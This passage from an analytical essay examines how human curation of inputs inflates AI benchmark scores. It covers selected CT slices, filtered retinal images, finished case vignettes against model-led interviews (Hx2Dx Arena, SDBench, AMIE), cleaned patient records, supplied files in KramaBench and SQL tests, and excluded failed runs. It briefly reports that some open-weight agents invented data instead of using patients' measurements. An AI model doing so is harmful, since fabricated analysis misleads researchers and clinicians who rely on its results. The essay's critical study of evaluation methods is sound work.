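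Part of this gain probably comes from the disease-rate effect again. Glöckler and Ropinski computed each score over the slices that the model inspected. The chosen 30 contain a higher proportion of diseased slices than the full 240, so a larger share of the model's alarms will be correct even if it reads every slice as before. Diseased slices that the program failed to choose also don't count against the model.

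*Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about scans, compared three slices at right angles to one another with the full set. Nobody had chosen the three slices for their content, so they gave no hint about where the disease lay. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2% with three slices and 35.9% with all of them, while InternVL3.5 scored 52.7% and 51.4%. Scores fell only slightly without the selection, partly because the full set appeared as one large mosaic of shrunken slices, which showed the models more of the scan in less detail.

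Models designed for volumes can show the opposite pattern. *SigVLP* (2026) reports that its system identified organs unevenly from one slice and became more stable with 64 to 256. In *CT-Bench* (2026), a test built on 20,335 lesions that radiologists had described and marked with boxes, models did markedly worse on questions that required several slices than on questions about one. Giving models the box around the lesion, which is further human help, had different effects on different tasks. The size of the curation gap for slices therefore depends on whether a model can use the extra images, which otherwise mostly lead to false alarms.

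### Letting software do the filtering

Developers can reply that this selection doesn't need a human. If a program rejects bad photographs or picks the slices, it becomes part of the system under test, and a high score on filtered images fairly describes how the system performs on the images it accepts.

Li and colleagues give the strongest support for this. They trained a filter to recognize poor retinal images, such as those with more than a third of the retina obscured. On three separate sets of images, it caught 96% to 97% of the poor ones and passed 97% to 99% of the good ones. The filter can alert the photographer while the patient is still there, so that the image can be retaken. If the second image is no better, they would have the system refer the patient, since a poor image is itself a sign of possible disease. They accept that this would send some healthy people to specialists.

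Filters in commercial products have done much worse. The Danish software found none of the poor photographs. In the Australian clinics, the software gave results for 29 of the 33 patients whose images the experts could not grade. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system installed at a health centre in Punjab, where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software recognized only 4 of the 50 as ungradable, and none of the 21 that were clouded by cataracts. A filter that misses this much can do harm if the staff trust it, as some of the Danish staff did.

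A strict filter also creates problems for nurses and patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that when Google tried its retinal system in Thai clinics, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Nurses often worked in rooms that they could not darken, and a rejection meant another attempt or a referral for the patient. Later programmes have tried to improve the photograph instead. The Punjab centre sealed the windows of its screening room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils.

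Success with one filter is little evidence of how another product will perform. Before choosing the system for Punjab, Duggal and colleagues ran three on the same 500 eyes. One accepted every eye as gradable and reported disease in 446, compared with 133 in the human reference. Duggal and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison by Lee and colleagues of seven retinal screening systems under real-world conditions, which found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. A buyer who knew only that retinal AI performs well on good images could not have predicted a given product's sensitivity within that range.

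The case for automatic selection is weaker for CT slices. The program in *XGLASS* ranks the slices of a chest scan by their relevance to a given disease. Its top ten included at least one diseased slice in 56% of cases, which was better than the rival selectors and compares with 49% expected for ten slices drawn at random. The rate was 45% for lung nodules and masses, which are small and can lie anywhere in the lung. An expert who picks a slice for a benchmark knows where the disease is and always picks a slice that shows it.

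## Giving the model a finished case description in diagnosis tests

Whoever writes a case description already knows the diagnosis and chooses what to include with it in mind. One patient in the test by Nori and colleagues was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and became intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. A vignette would mention the hand sanitizer, leaving little diagnostic work to do. When OpenAI's o3 had to investigate the case itself, it suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. Inside the researchers' five-role program, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the program reached the right diagnosis for $795.

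A vignette supplies the facts of a case and hints at which of them matter. Even a negative answer, such as "no recent travel," shows that travel was worth asking about. An unusual test in the record hints at what the doctors suspected.

### Hx2Dx Arena

Hx2Dx Arena, a benchmark by Ravenda and colleagues, measures the effect of this help. A program first splits each of the 1,000 published cases into three files. One file holds the final diagnosis. Another, the registry, lists every examination and test in the report with its result in the original format, such as an image for a chest X-ray or a table for a blood panel. The third is a script of what the patient could plausibly say about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits.

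The model under test plays the doctor. It starts with a one-sentence referral and has up to 50 turns to question the patient and order tests. In the matched version, it gets all the information at once. Another model plays the patient and answers only what the doctor asks, briefly and in everyday words. Ravenda and colleagues chose this style because a talkative patient who recited the script at the first open question would in effect give the doctor a vignette.

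Every model did worse when it had to conduct the interview:

| Model | Full case supplied | Own interview | Loss | Interview by GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 points | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 points | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 points | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 points | 52.2% |
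| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 points | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 points | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 points | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna ranked first on finished cases but third in the interviews. A hospital that used the finished-case scores to choose a model for interviewing patients would have passed over two better ones. Losses in points also understate how heavily the weaker models depended on the prepared case. Gemma lost fewer points than Luna, but it started from a lower score and kept a smaller share of it in the interviews, 47% compared with Luna's 56%. GLM kept 68% and Ministral 39%.

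Longer interviews didn't help by themselves. Luna and Gemma both used nearly all their turns, but Luna was 22 points more accurate. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a correct one. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions and tests matters more than their number. But GLM, the best interviewer, ordered markedly more tests than any other model, in a simulation where tests cost nothing.

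Accuracy in the interviews also varied by specialty. Averaged over the seven models, it was 27% for lung diseases, where the decisive evidence often comes from scans, breathing tests or a patient's exposures at work. It was 52% for hormonal disorders, where the complaint points more directly to specific blood tests. These figures measure accuracy in the interviews, not how much accuracy fell without a finished case description, so a low figure may only mean that the diseases are hard to diagnose.

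### Diagnosing from another model's interview

To find out whether the other six models had failed to collect the facts or had misinterpreted them, Ravenda and colleagues had them diagnose from GLM's interviews. All six improved (last column of the table). The three weakest interviewers gained 19 to 24 points, or 65% to 71% of what they had lost. Luna gained 8.9 points and did slightly better than GLM with the same interviews, though the difference could be due to chance. Luna therefore seems to interpret evidence as well as GLM does, and to have scored lower before because of its interviewing.

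The experiment is good evidence that poor questioning holds back the weak interviewers, but poor questioning explains less of the loss for the strong models. Luna recovered only 24% of its loss and DeepSeek 15%, and Luna remained 27.6 points below its score on finished cases. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remainder to facts that GLM never uncovered. That may be right, but a finished case differs from an interview in other ways. It presents the facts together instead of scattering them over dozens of turns. It also includes every test the original doctors chose, and Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests alone may point to the diagnosis. Rewriting GLM's findings as a short case description, with nothing added, could separate these effects. If the models did no better with that description than with the interview, the missing material would explain the rest of the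 loss.

The interviews also gave the other models GLM's interpretations along with the facts. They contained GLM's written readings of the images, so a model that reads scans badly got a reading with each scan. GLM's questions also point toward particular diagnoses. Some of the weaker models' gain may therefore come from GLM's interpretation, which the experiment was supposed to exclude.

### How the simulation affects the loss

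The model can't get results for tests that the original doctors never ran. This rule gives the hint that can make the measured loss too small, but it can also block a sensible route to the diagnosis that those doctors didn't take, which makes the loss too large. The 50-turn limit may have held back Luna in particular, although the physicians in Nori and colleagues' study averaged only 14 questions and tests per case.

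Memorisation could also widen the gap. The cases go back to 1992, and some may have been in the models' training data. A model is more likely to recognise a published case from its full details than from a one-sentence referral, so memorisation would mainly raise the score on finished cases. Ravenda and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by comparing older cases with newer ones.

The main results count partially correct answers. If only exact diagnoses count, GLM's interview score falls from 54.4% to 36.6% and Luna's from 47.4% to 27.6%, and none of the three weakest models reaches 8%. The four strongest models keep their order. A strict rule would probably increase the loss from replacing the finished case with an interview, because an exact diagnosis often depends on a biopsy, a culture or a genetic test late in the investigation. The finished case includes those results, but an interviewer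 has to think to ask for them.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, looks up the test results and grades the answers, and it is also one of the seven models tested. It might favour answers phrased like its own, but it placed fourth, which does not suggest a large advantage.

The narrow range of participants limits the conclusion more seriously. The seven models didn't include the leading companies' strongest ones, no physicians took the test, and all the patients could speak for themselves. The results show a large loss for these models with these patients, but they don't show how much a doctor or the best available model would lose.

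### Sequential tests with larger and smaller losses

SDBench, the benchmark that Nori and colleagues built at Microsoft, suggests that the loss can be smaller. o3 scored 78.6% after gathering the evidence itself, so a complete file could have added at most 21.4 points. Each of the seven models in Hx2Dx Arena lost more than that. SDBench also grades more strictly, accepting an answer only if it would lead to largely the same care as the exact diagnosis, so naming the right category of disease isn't enough.

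The difference probably comes more from the simulated hospital than from o3, which is older than GPT-6 Luna. SDBench opens with two or three sentences instead of one, answers questions in clinical language, and supplies a plausible result for any test. The program that answers has access to the final diagnosis and could reveal it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none of them had revealed the diagnosis. The measured loss can therefore depend heavily on how readily the simulation provides information.

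SDBench also puts a price on each visit and test, which exposes a cost of gathering that accuracy alone conceals:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the five-role program, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 in the five-role program, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

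When given a budget, the five-role program matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost, so o3 on its own must have ordered many tests it didn't need. This waste doesn't show up when the model is given a finished case description, because the doctors have already decided which tests to order.

The physicians spent about as much per case as GPT-4o and were right less than half as often, so low spending doesn't explain their low score. It may be partly because Nori and colleagues barred them from using reference works and asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They took 11.8 minutes per case on average. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This didn't favour the models, which tended to do better on the recent cases.

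In *DDx-TRACE* (2026), models scored only slightly lower when they had to gather the evidence themselves. The test uses teaching cases from neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system. A model reads the patient's history, requests scans one at a time and names a diagnosis, which is scored from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.39 when they chose the scans and 0.42 when they received all the images at once. Adding an expert's written findings to the scans they requested raised the average from 0.39 to 0.58, so their main weakness was reading the scans. Choosing scans may also have been easy, since the median case had only four sets of images to request.

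Even so, correct answers in this test were often based on incomplete evidence. Physicians had marked which scans were essential in each case. The most thorough model, Gemini 3 Flash, both had all the essential scans and reached an adequate diagnosis in only 30.9% of cases.

Supplying the facts made a far greater difference in *DynamicDx*, where models watch a video of a neurological patient, ask about the history and order tests. When the researchers replaced the models' own orders with the decisive test results, accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points, to between 73% and 93%. These results helped more than a complete record would, because annotators had picked out the ones that settled each case. With only 71 cases, the size of the gain is uncertain, but even its lower end is far above the difference that the extra scans made in *DDx-TRACE*. A case description seems to help much more when it contains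 selected and interpreted findings than when it contains raw images that the model cannot read.

### Knowing when the facts suffice

A vignette also suggests that its facts are enough for a diagnosis, but hospital records don't always contain enough. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, collected 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, choosing patients with stable diagnoses and detailed notes. Even so, two psychiatrists agreed that 9% of the notes were insufficient for a diagnosis, and they disagreed about another 10%. Anonymization had removed some details, which may partly explain these results.

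The researchers gave models the complete notes and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. A test in which every case has an answer cannot detect this failure, and it rewards a model for always guessing.

Models also tend to answer too early when evidence arrives gradually. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 cases one finding at a time in a fixed order, so the models only had to decide when to answer, not what to ask for. Three other language models had marked when the evidence became sufficient. Making the tested models wait until then raised their accuracy by 30 to 48 points on the cases they had answered too soon.

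Some of the loss in an interview could therefore come from stopping early rather than from asking poor questions. Stopping early probably wasn't the main cause in Hx2Dx Arena, where the unsuccessful interviews were no shorter than the successful ones, though even a long interview can end before the decisive finding.

### When members of the public supply the facts

In all these tests a program or a record supplies the facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people supply them instead. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama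 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

When the models received the scenario text directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. This second gap was much smaller, partly because the models alone were not very good at choosing an action.

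Only part of the 60-point fall in naming conditions resembles a curation gap. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, so roughly 26 points were lost before the model had named anything relevant, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The first loss depends on the facts the model received and how it used them. The second depends on whether people recognised and accepted good advice, and a better case description would not necessarily fix that. The scoring may exaggerate the second loss, because one relevant condition was enough for success and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while the models mentioned 2.21 per conversation.

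Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

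Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a language model in place of the participants. The model received the same scenarios and consulted the same assistants. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and its results didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. A simulated patient may therefore make an interview look easier than it is, so the losses measured in Hx2Dx Arena could be too small. The comparison isn't exact, since the simulated user in Bean and colleagues' study had to give the final answer as well as describe the symptoms.

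The study is a limited guide to current practice for two reasons. Its models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether the higher test scores of newer models would help real users. Its participants were also healthy people working from a written description, so they too had a small vignette. Real patients know more about how they feel, but nobody has written down the relevant symptoms for them.

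### Trials with patients

Basu (2026), commenting on a trial of a hospital chatbot, describes evidence from live clinical care as scarce and the existing trials as narrow. The trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see a specialist without it. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used it alone. This result is about doctors' time, and a consultation can be shorter because the report is good or because the doctor trusts a poor one.

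Diagnostic accuracy remained good in a smaller trial. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent appointments described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days beforehand. The system asked its own questions, tracked what information was still missing, and listed possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians established the final diagnosis from each patient's records.

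AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each of the 98 patients who also saw a doctor. The list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, with that diagnosis among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE had only the chat to work from, while many of the doctors could examine the patient.

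However, the doctors' diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's, because the clinic had sent them the chat with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read the chat, the doctors said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE's list could have influenced the answer that the researchers later used to grade AMIE. AMIE's accuracy remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, although it tended to be somewhat lower than in the others.

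People had also simplified the task before the chat began. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, and the researchers accepted only patients with a single complaint, English as their main language and a computer at home. They excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients got through this screening because the recorded reason for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss, and the researchers removed them when this came up in the chat. A physician watched every conversation and could intervene, but never had to stop one.

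Much of this selection matches the intended use, since a clinic could screen patients the same way before offering such a chat. Within those limits, AMIE collected enough information from real patients to produce useful diagnoses, whereas users in Bean and colleagues' study rarely got useful diagnoses from general chatbots. AMIE led the questioning, and a doctor rather than the patient judged its suggestions. The trial didn't also test AMIE on finished descriptions of the same patients, so we don't know whether interviewing them reduced its accuracy, or by how much.

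## Cleaning datasets before models are tested on them

After data is collected, someone has to clean it. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025), a test of data analysis from raw files, includes a question about how often the water at a certain beach exceeded the limit for bacteria in the summer of 2016. The files mark missing values with the letter M, and a column headed "Beach Name" combines the name of the beach with the sampling location. An analyst has to notice these things before calculating anything, but a model that receives a cleaned table does not.

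Each kind of cleaning removes a different difficulty:

| What people do | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | Decide what a gap means, and answer in spite of it |
| Correct wrong labels | Nothing, if the label was plainly wrong. If people drop disputed cases instead, the model avoids the hardest ones |
| Join tables | Work out which entries refer to the same patient or customer |
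| Rename columns and codes | Work out what an abbreviation stands for |
| Remove outliers | Tell a faulty reading from a real emergency |
| Hand over the relevant file or document | Find it among all the others |

### Filtering patient records

In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such steps one at a time. They worked mainly with MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records, and took seven vital signs for each of a patient's first 24 hours, or 168 values per patient. A standard prediction program called a random forest used these values to estimate whether the patient would die in hospital and whether they would need more than three days of intensive care.

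Eleven filters were applied separately to the raw data. Seven delete impossible readings, with one filter for each vital sign. Another fills gaps with the average of the three nearest readings in time. The remaining three drop whole patients: those with any vital sign missing for ten hours in a row, those with all seven missing for two hours in a row, and those with at least 10% of the 168 values missing.

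Subedar and colleagues use their heart-rate filter as an example of sound cleaning. The highest heart rate in the raw data was 9,999,999 beats per minute. The filter removed only about 500 of 1.16 million entries, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 9,292 to 24, while the median stayed at 86. They set the upper limit at 600 because a heart in ventricular fibrillation, a deadly rhythm disorder, can reach 500, so the filter keeps the emergencies that a doctor would most want the program to recognise.

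Deleting all the impossible readings slightly lowered accuracy in predicting long stays. Subedar and colleagues still recommend deleting them, because the faulty values may have happened to be more common in one group of patients. A model that used this pattern could score higher for a reason no hospital should rely on, so cleaning can improve a test even when it lowers the score.

The filters that drop patients are harder to defend. A monitor often stops recording because the patient is in surgery, having a scan or moving to another ward, so gaps probably reflect how ill the patient is. Dropping these patients leaves a group with unusually regular records. Subedar and colleagues contradict themselves about how this affects predictions of death. They write in one passage that all three filters make survivors and non-survivors harder to tell apart and lower the scores, but in another that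 the 10% filter separates the two groups and raises the scores. The direction of the effect is uncertain, but the filters changed the task in both accounts.

Subedar and colleagues propose a two-part diagnostic to detect such changes. Researchers first compare the average of each vital sign before and after filtering, separately for each outcome group. If the averages shift differently for patients who died and patients who survived, researchers should find out why. For heart rate, the reason was a few absurd values. Researchers then apply McNemar's test to the predictions made with and without the filter. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the filter had no real effect. Subedar and colleagues consider a filter harmless if the averages shift only slightly and in the same direction and p is above 0.05. They would investigate if p is between 0.0001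 and 0.05, and they conclude that the filter has changed the problem if p is below 0.0001.

The comparison of averages is useful, but the p-value thresholds are unreliable because p depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. Suppose that, among 46,000 patients, a filter corrects 400 wrong predictions and makes 290 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by only 0.24 percentage points, but p is about 0.00003, low enough for the filter to fail. The diagnostic can also miss a filter that fills in empty cells, because the averages leave those cells out and barely change once they are filled.

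The experiment doesn't directly measure a curation gap either, because each filter changes both the training data and the test data. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one program and scoring it on all patients, then on only those the filter keeps, as Krogh and colleagues did with ungradable retinal images.

How the data is cleaned doesn't always matter much. Subedar and colleagues compared their own processing with MIMIC-Extract, a widely used program for preparing the same database, and found similar performance with both at their standard settings. But the same filter could help with one prediction and hurt another. When two papers report different scores on the same database, the difference may come from the filters rather than the models.

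### Case reports that supply both the question and the answer

Cleaning can also make the answer available to a model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, studied programs that diagnose rare diseases with the Human Phenotype Ontology. This public catalogue lists the known symptoms of each disease and cites a source for each entry. The programs compare a patient's symptoms with each disease's list and rank the diseases by how well they match.

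Both the catalogue and the test cases often come from published case reports. When a doctor describes a child with a rare disorder, one group of curators may turn the child's symptoms into a test case, while another adds the same symptoms to the disorder's entry in the catalogue. The program then compares the child's symptoms with an entry based partly on those symptoms.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect using old releases of the catalogue. They took 991 patients from 154 publications and left each patient's list of symptoms unchanged. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point when the correct disease comes first, 0.5 when it comes second and 0.1 when it comes tenth, then averages the points.

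| What the program could consult | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| The last release before the catalogue cited the patient's case report | 0.26 |
| The first release that cited it | 0.84 |
| That same release without any entry citing the report | 0.05 |

General growth of the catalogue doesn't explain the rise, because the score for publications that the catalogue had not newly cited rose by only 0.002 over the same periods. Two other ranking programs also depended on the reports.

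The fall to 0.05 overstates how much the program needed the report. Removing the report doesn't restore the older catalogue, because rival diseases had gained entries since then. The researchers also deleted every entry that cited the report, even if other publications supported it. When they deleted only entries with no other source, the report's estimated effect was 0.37 instead of 0.79, though on a somewhat different set of cases.

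Nobody has yet published a report on a new patient, so 0.26 is probably a better guide to performance than 0.84. Ahmed and colleagues accept the use of up-to-date knowledge, which a doctor would want the program to have, but object to calling the result diagnostic reasoning when the program can consult a description of the test patient. The study covers ranking programs, not language models, but a language model that can search the medical literature could find the report in the same way.

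Curation also loses details, which can make a case harder. A list of symptoms may not distinguish those the doctor ruled out from those nobody checked. Of 9,722 links between diseases and symptoms in published cases, only 35.5% appeared in the 2021 catalogue. The order of events is also easy to lose. In hospital records, Ahmed and colleagues could tell which of two diagnoses came first for 77% of pairs. After they deleted three quarters of the encounters, they could still see both diagnoses for 79% of the pairs, but could tell the order for only 13%. A model that gets a case with missing details wrong may have lacked information that the patient's doctor had.

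### From raw files to an answer

In *KramaBench*, the model has to find the right data itself. Lai and colleagues wrote 104 questions about 1,764 files in six fields, including astronomy, law and wildfire prevention. One question asks how much money people in the United States lost to fraud in 2024, and the answer lies somewhere among 136 files. In a matched comparison, the same systems received only the files they needed:

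| System | All files | Only the right files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a research agent | 55.8% | 60.7% |
| o3 in the same research agent | 28.1% | 25.9% |
| o3 in a simpler program that samples each file once | 25.0% | 43.7% |

The curation gap was 5 points for the first system and almost 19 for the third. The second system's small drop is well within the variation between its runs. An agent that can open and reopen files seems to depend less on somebody else's choice of files than a program that is given one sample of each. Nine data-science practitioners scored 76.8% working from all the files.

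Lai and colleagues also scored the separate steps. The simpler program with o3 scored 25.0% on whole tasks and 38.0% on designing a suitable sequence of steps, but only 22.1% on carrying out single steps. The single-step score is probably lower than the whole-task score because the two measure different things. A step might ask how many beaches there are, which has one correct answer, but a system can sometimes answer the full question in another way. Memory is a less likely explanation for this system, because its score hardly changed when the researchers replaced real names and numbers with invented ones. But the score of the research agent with Claude fell to 13% on the altered data, so some of its success may have come from what it already knew.

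These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *SANA*, Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer but small models on 83 of the same tasks and on 135 tasks from LakeQA, whose collection holds about 40 million sources. The researchers could replace three parts of the models' work with near-perfect help: a correct plan, a search tool that returns only relevant files, and an analysis tool that repairs the model's code or looks up the verified result.

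| Model and test | Ordinary tools | All three kinds of help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, KramaBench | 62.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, KramaBench | 44.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, LakeQA | 56.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, LakeQA | 20.7% | 37.0% |

The gaps range from 16 to 43 points. They are upper limits, because the tools used the answer key and no human assistant would be that reliable. To isolate the effect of finding files, Wijaya and colleagues kept the plan and the analysis near-perfect and compared a keyword search with handing over the right files at the start. Handing over the files added 6 to 8 points on KramaBench and 14 to 29 on LakeQA, where there was far more to search through.

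Giving a model prepared measurements can improve its analysis without making its final answers much more accurate. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, tested whether AI systems could check medical hypotheses against heart and brain scans. One such hypothesis is that patients with a certain heart disease pump out a smaller share of the heart's blood with each beat. In one condition, a model received a table of measurements for each patient. In another, it had to write code that selected the patients and calculated the measurements from outlines of the heart or tumour. GPT-5.2 reached the right statistical result in 64% of runs with the table and 53% without it. For the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 58% and 39%. Yet the models' final verdicts on the hypotheses were about equally accurate in both conditions. A model can often guess from general medical knowledge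 whether a hypothesis is true, so grading only the verdicts would not have shown how much the table helped.

In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had seven models each produce five complete projects. For each project, the model had to choose a research question, download and clean public data from the city of Toronto, test the data, draw figures and write a paper. Another model graded the projects against a rubric with 17 categories and 45 points, which the researchers had developed on 40 student projects.

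Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85%, GPT-5.2 82%, Gemini 3 Flash 78%, Grok-4 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 59%, Llama 4 51% and the older GPT-4o 32%. For students, 80% is the boundary between a B+ and an A−. The models did well on titles but worse on explaining how a real event becomes an entry in a dataset, which is the kind of understanding cleaning requires.

The models still received much human help in these projects. Students could choose any of the city's datasets, but the models were limited to three because in early trials they had often picked unsuitable data and been unable to finish. Hughes and Alexander also divided the work into nine steps, gave the model the relevant part of the rubric at each step, and sent back the error message when a step failed. Students saw the rubric too. The models' task was harder in one respect, because they saw only the first two lines of each file before writing the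 code to clean it. The researchers did not score the models without the help, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

### Tidy and realistic databases

Companies keep much of their data in databases that people query in a language called SQL. In a common test, a model turns a question in everyday language into an SQL query, and a program checks whether the query returns the right result. Spider 1.0, from 2018, uses small databases with an average of 27 columns. Its successor, *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024), draws on databases that companies use for work such as web analytics, with an average of about 800 columns.

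Of the methods tested on both Spider 1.0 and Spider 2.0-lite, the one that did best on the newer databases used GPT-4o. It scored 86.6% on Spider 1.0 and 5.7% on Spider 2.0-lite, a version of Spider 2.0 that still supplies the list of columns and the necessary documents. The questions changed along with the databases, so this 81-point difference is not a curation gap. The correct queries in the new test are almost eight times as long and use special functions that the old one lacks.

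The errors suggest that untidy databases account for part of the fall. In a sample of 300 examples, 28% of the errors involved the wrong tables or columns, and 8% involved joining tables incorrectly, often because the database didn't record which columns matched. Another 36% were mistakes of analysis, such as misusing a function or planning the query badly, which tidying the database wouldn't fix. The models tested are old, so their low scores don't show what current models can do, but the contrast between the two tests still shows that a high score on small databases guarantees little.

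Clean databases can also make a skill look solved. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that chose the right tables with an average F1 score of 95.8% on the clean databases of BIRD, another SQL benchmark. The paper concludes that small, curated databases cannot measure how well a system finds data in a large collection.

Supplying documents made surprisingly little difference in Spider 2.0. For each question, Lei and colleagues picked out the manual pages that explained the functions it might need. With these pages, GPT-4o's score rose from 5.7% to 5.9%, while OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 12.6% to 9.5%. The models could mostly recall the functions without the manual but failed to apply them to what the user wanted.

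### Leaving out failed runs

Researchers can also clean the results after a test by leaving out runs in which the system crashed or returned nothing usable. Like grading, this affects the score but isn't human curation.

VERITAS is a team of AI agents that plans an analysis, measures the scans, writes the statistical code and gives a verdict. Stoffl and colleagues ran it ten times on each hypothesis, once with small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and once with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, which they call frontier models. They report accuracy both for completed runs and for all runs, counting failures as wrong:

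| | Completed runs | All runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 71.4% | 58.8% | 12.6 points |
| Frontier models | 81.0% | 75.6% | 5.4 points |

The open-weight models gave about 347 correct verdicts, out of 486 completed runs and 590 runs in total. Excluding failed runs raises the weaker system's accuracy more, because it fails more often. The frontier models lead by 9.6 percentage points on completed runs and by 16.8 on all runs. The open-weight models failed most on the difficult brain-tumour hypotheses, where counting failed runs lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 33.7%.

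Counting all runs instead of only completed ones can also reverse a comparison. A single open-weight model that wrote one script and always returned an answer was right 63.2% of the time. The team of open-weight agents did better than this on completed runs but worse on all runs. With frontier models, the team still beat the single model when all runs were counted, but its lead fell from 8 points to 3.

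Leaving out a run is fair if something outside the system, such as a power cut, made it fail, but most of these failures came from the system itself. The open-weight agents failed most often at the statistical stage, usually because they had invented data instead of using the patients' measurements. A researcher who used the system would have to deal with those failures. In their study of case reports, Ahmed and colleagues followed the stricter rule of giving zero points whenever a program failed to rank the correct disease.

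### When cleaning is justified

The best argument for cleaning is that some errors would make any system fail. Reviewers who first checked the questions and answers for Spider 2.0 found errors in 45% of the examples. After corrections, a second round found errors in 5%, which the team also fixed. Without these fixes, even a perfect system could have failed many questions. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), which builds on the benchmark, reports that many questions were found after publication to have several valid answers, although the original key accepted only one, so the maintainers have kept updating the grading. These repairs, and others such as adding a missing file path to a coding task, give systems credit for ability they already had.

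Cleaning also makes results comparable. If every team prepares the hospital records in its own way, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better model. A shared, cleaned dataset fixes this, but it supports conclusions only about the cleaned task. In *KramaBench*, the two programs that ran o3 were about equal when they had to search all the files. When both were given only the right files, the simpler program led by 18 points. That second result would have misled a company that wanted a system to search its own files.

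Whether the defence holds for a particular step depends largely on whether the eventual user could take the same step. A hospital can automatically delete impossible heart rates for every new patient, so a score on the filtered readings describes what the hospital would get. But it can't drop a patient whose monitor recorded nothing for ten hours, because it still has to treat that patient. Likewise, a test that supplies the relevant spreadsheet is realistic for someone who uploads a single file and asks a question about it, but not for a company that expects the model to find the file.

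## Rewriting software tasks so that they can be solved and graded

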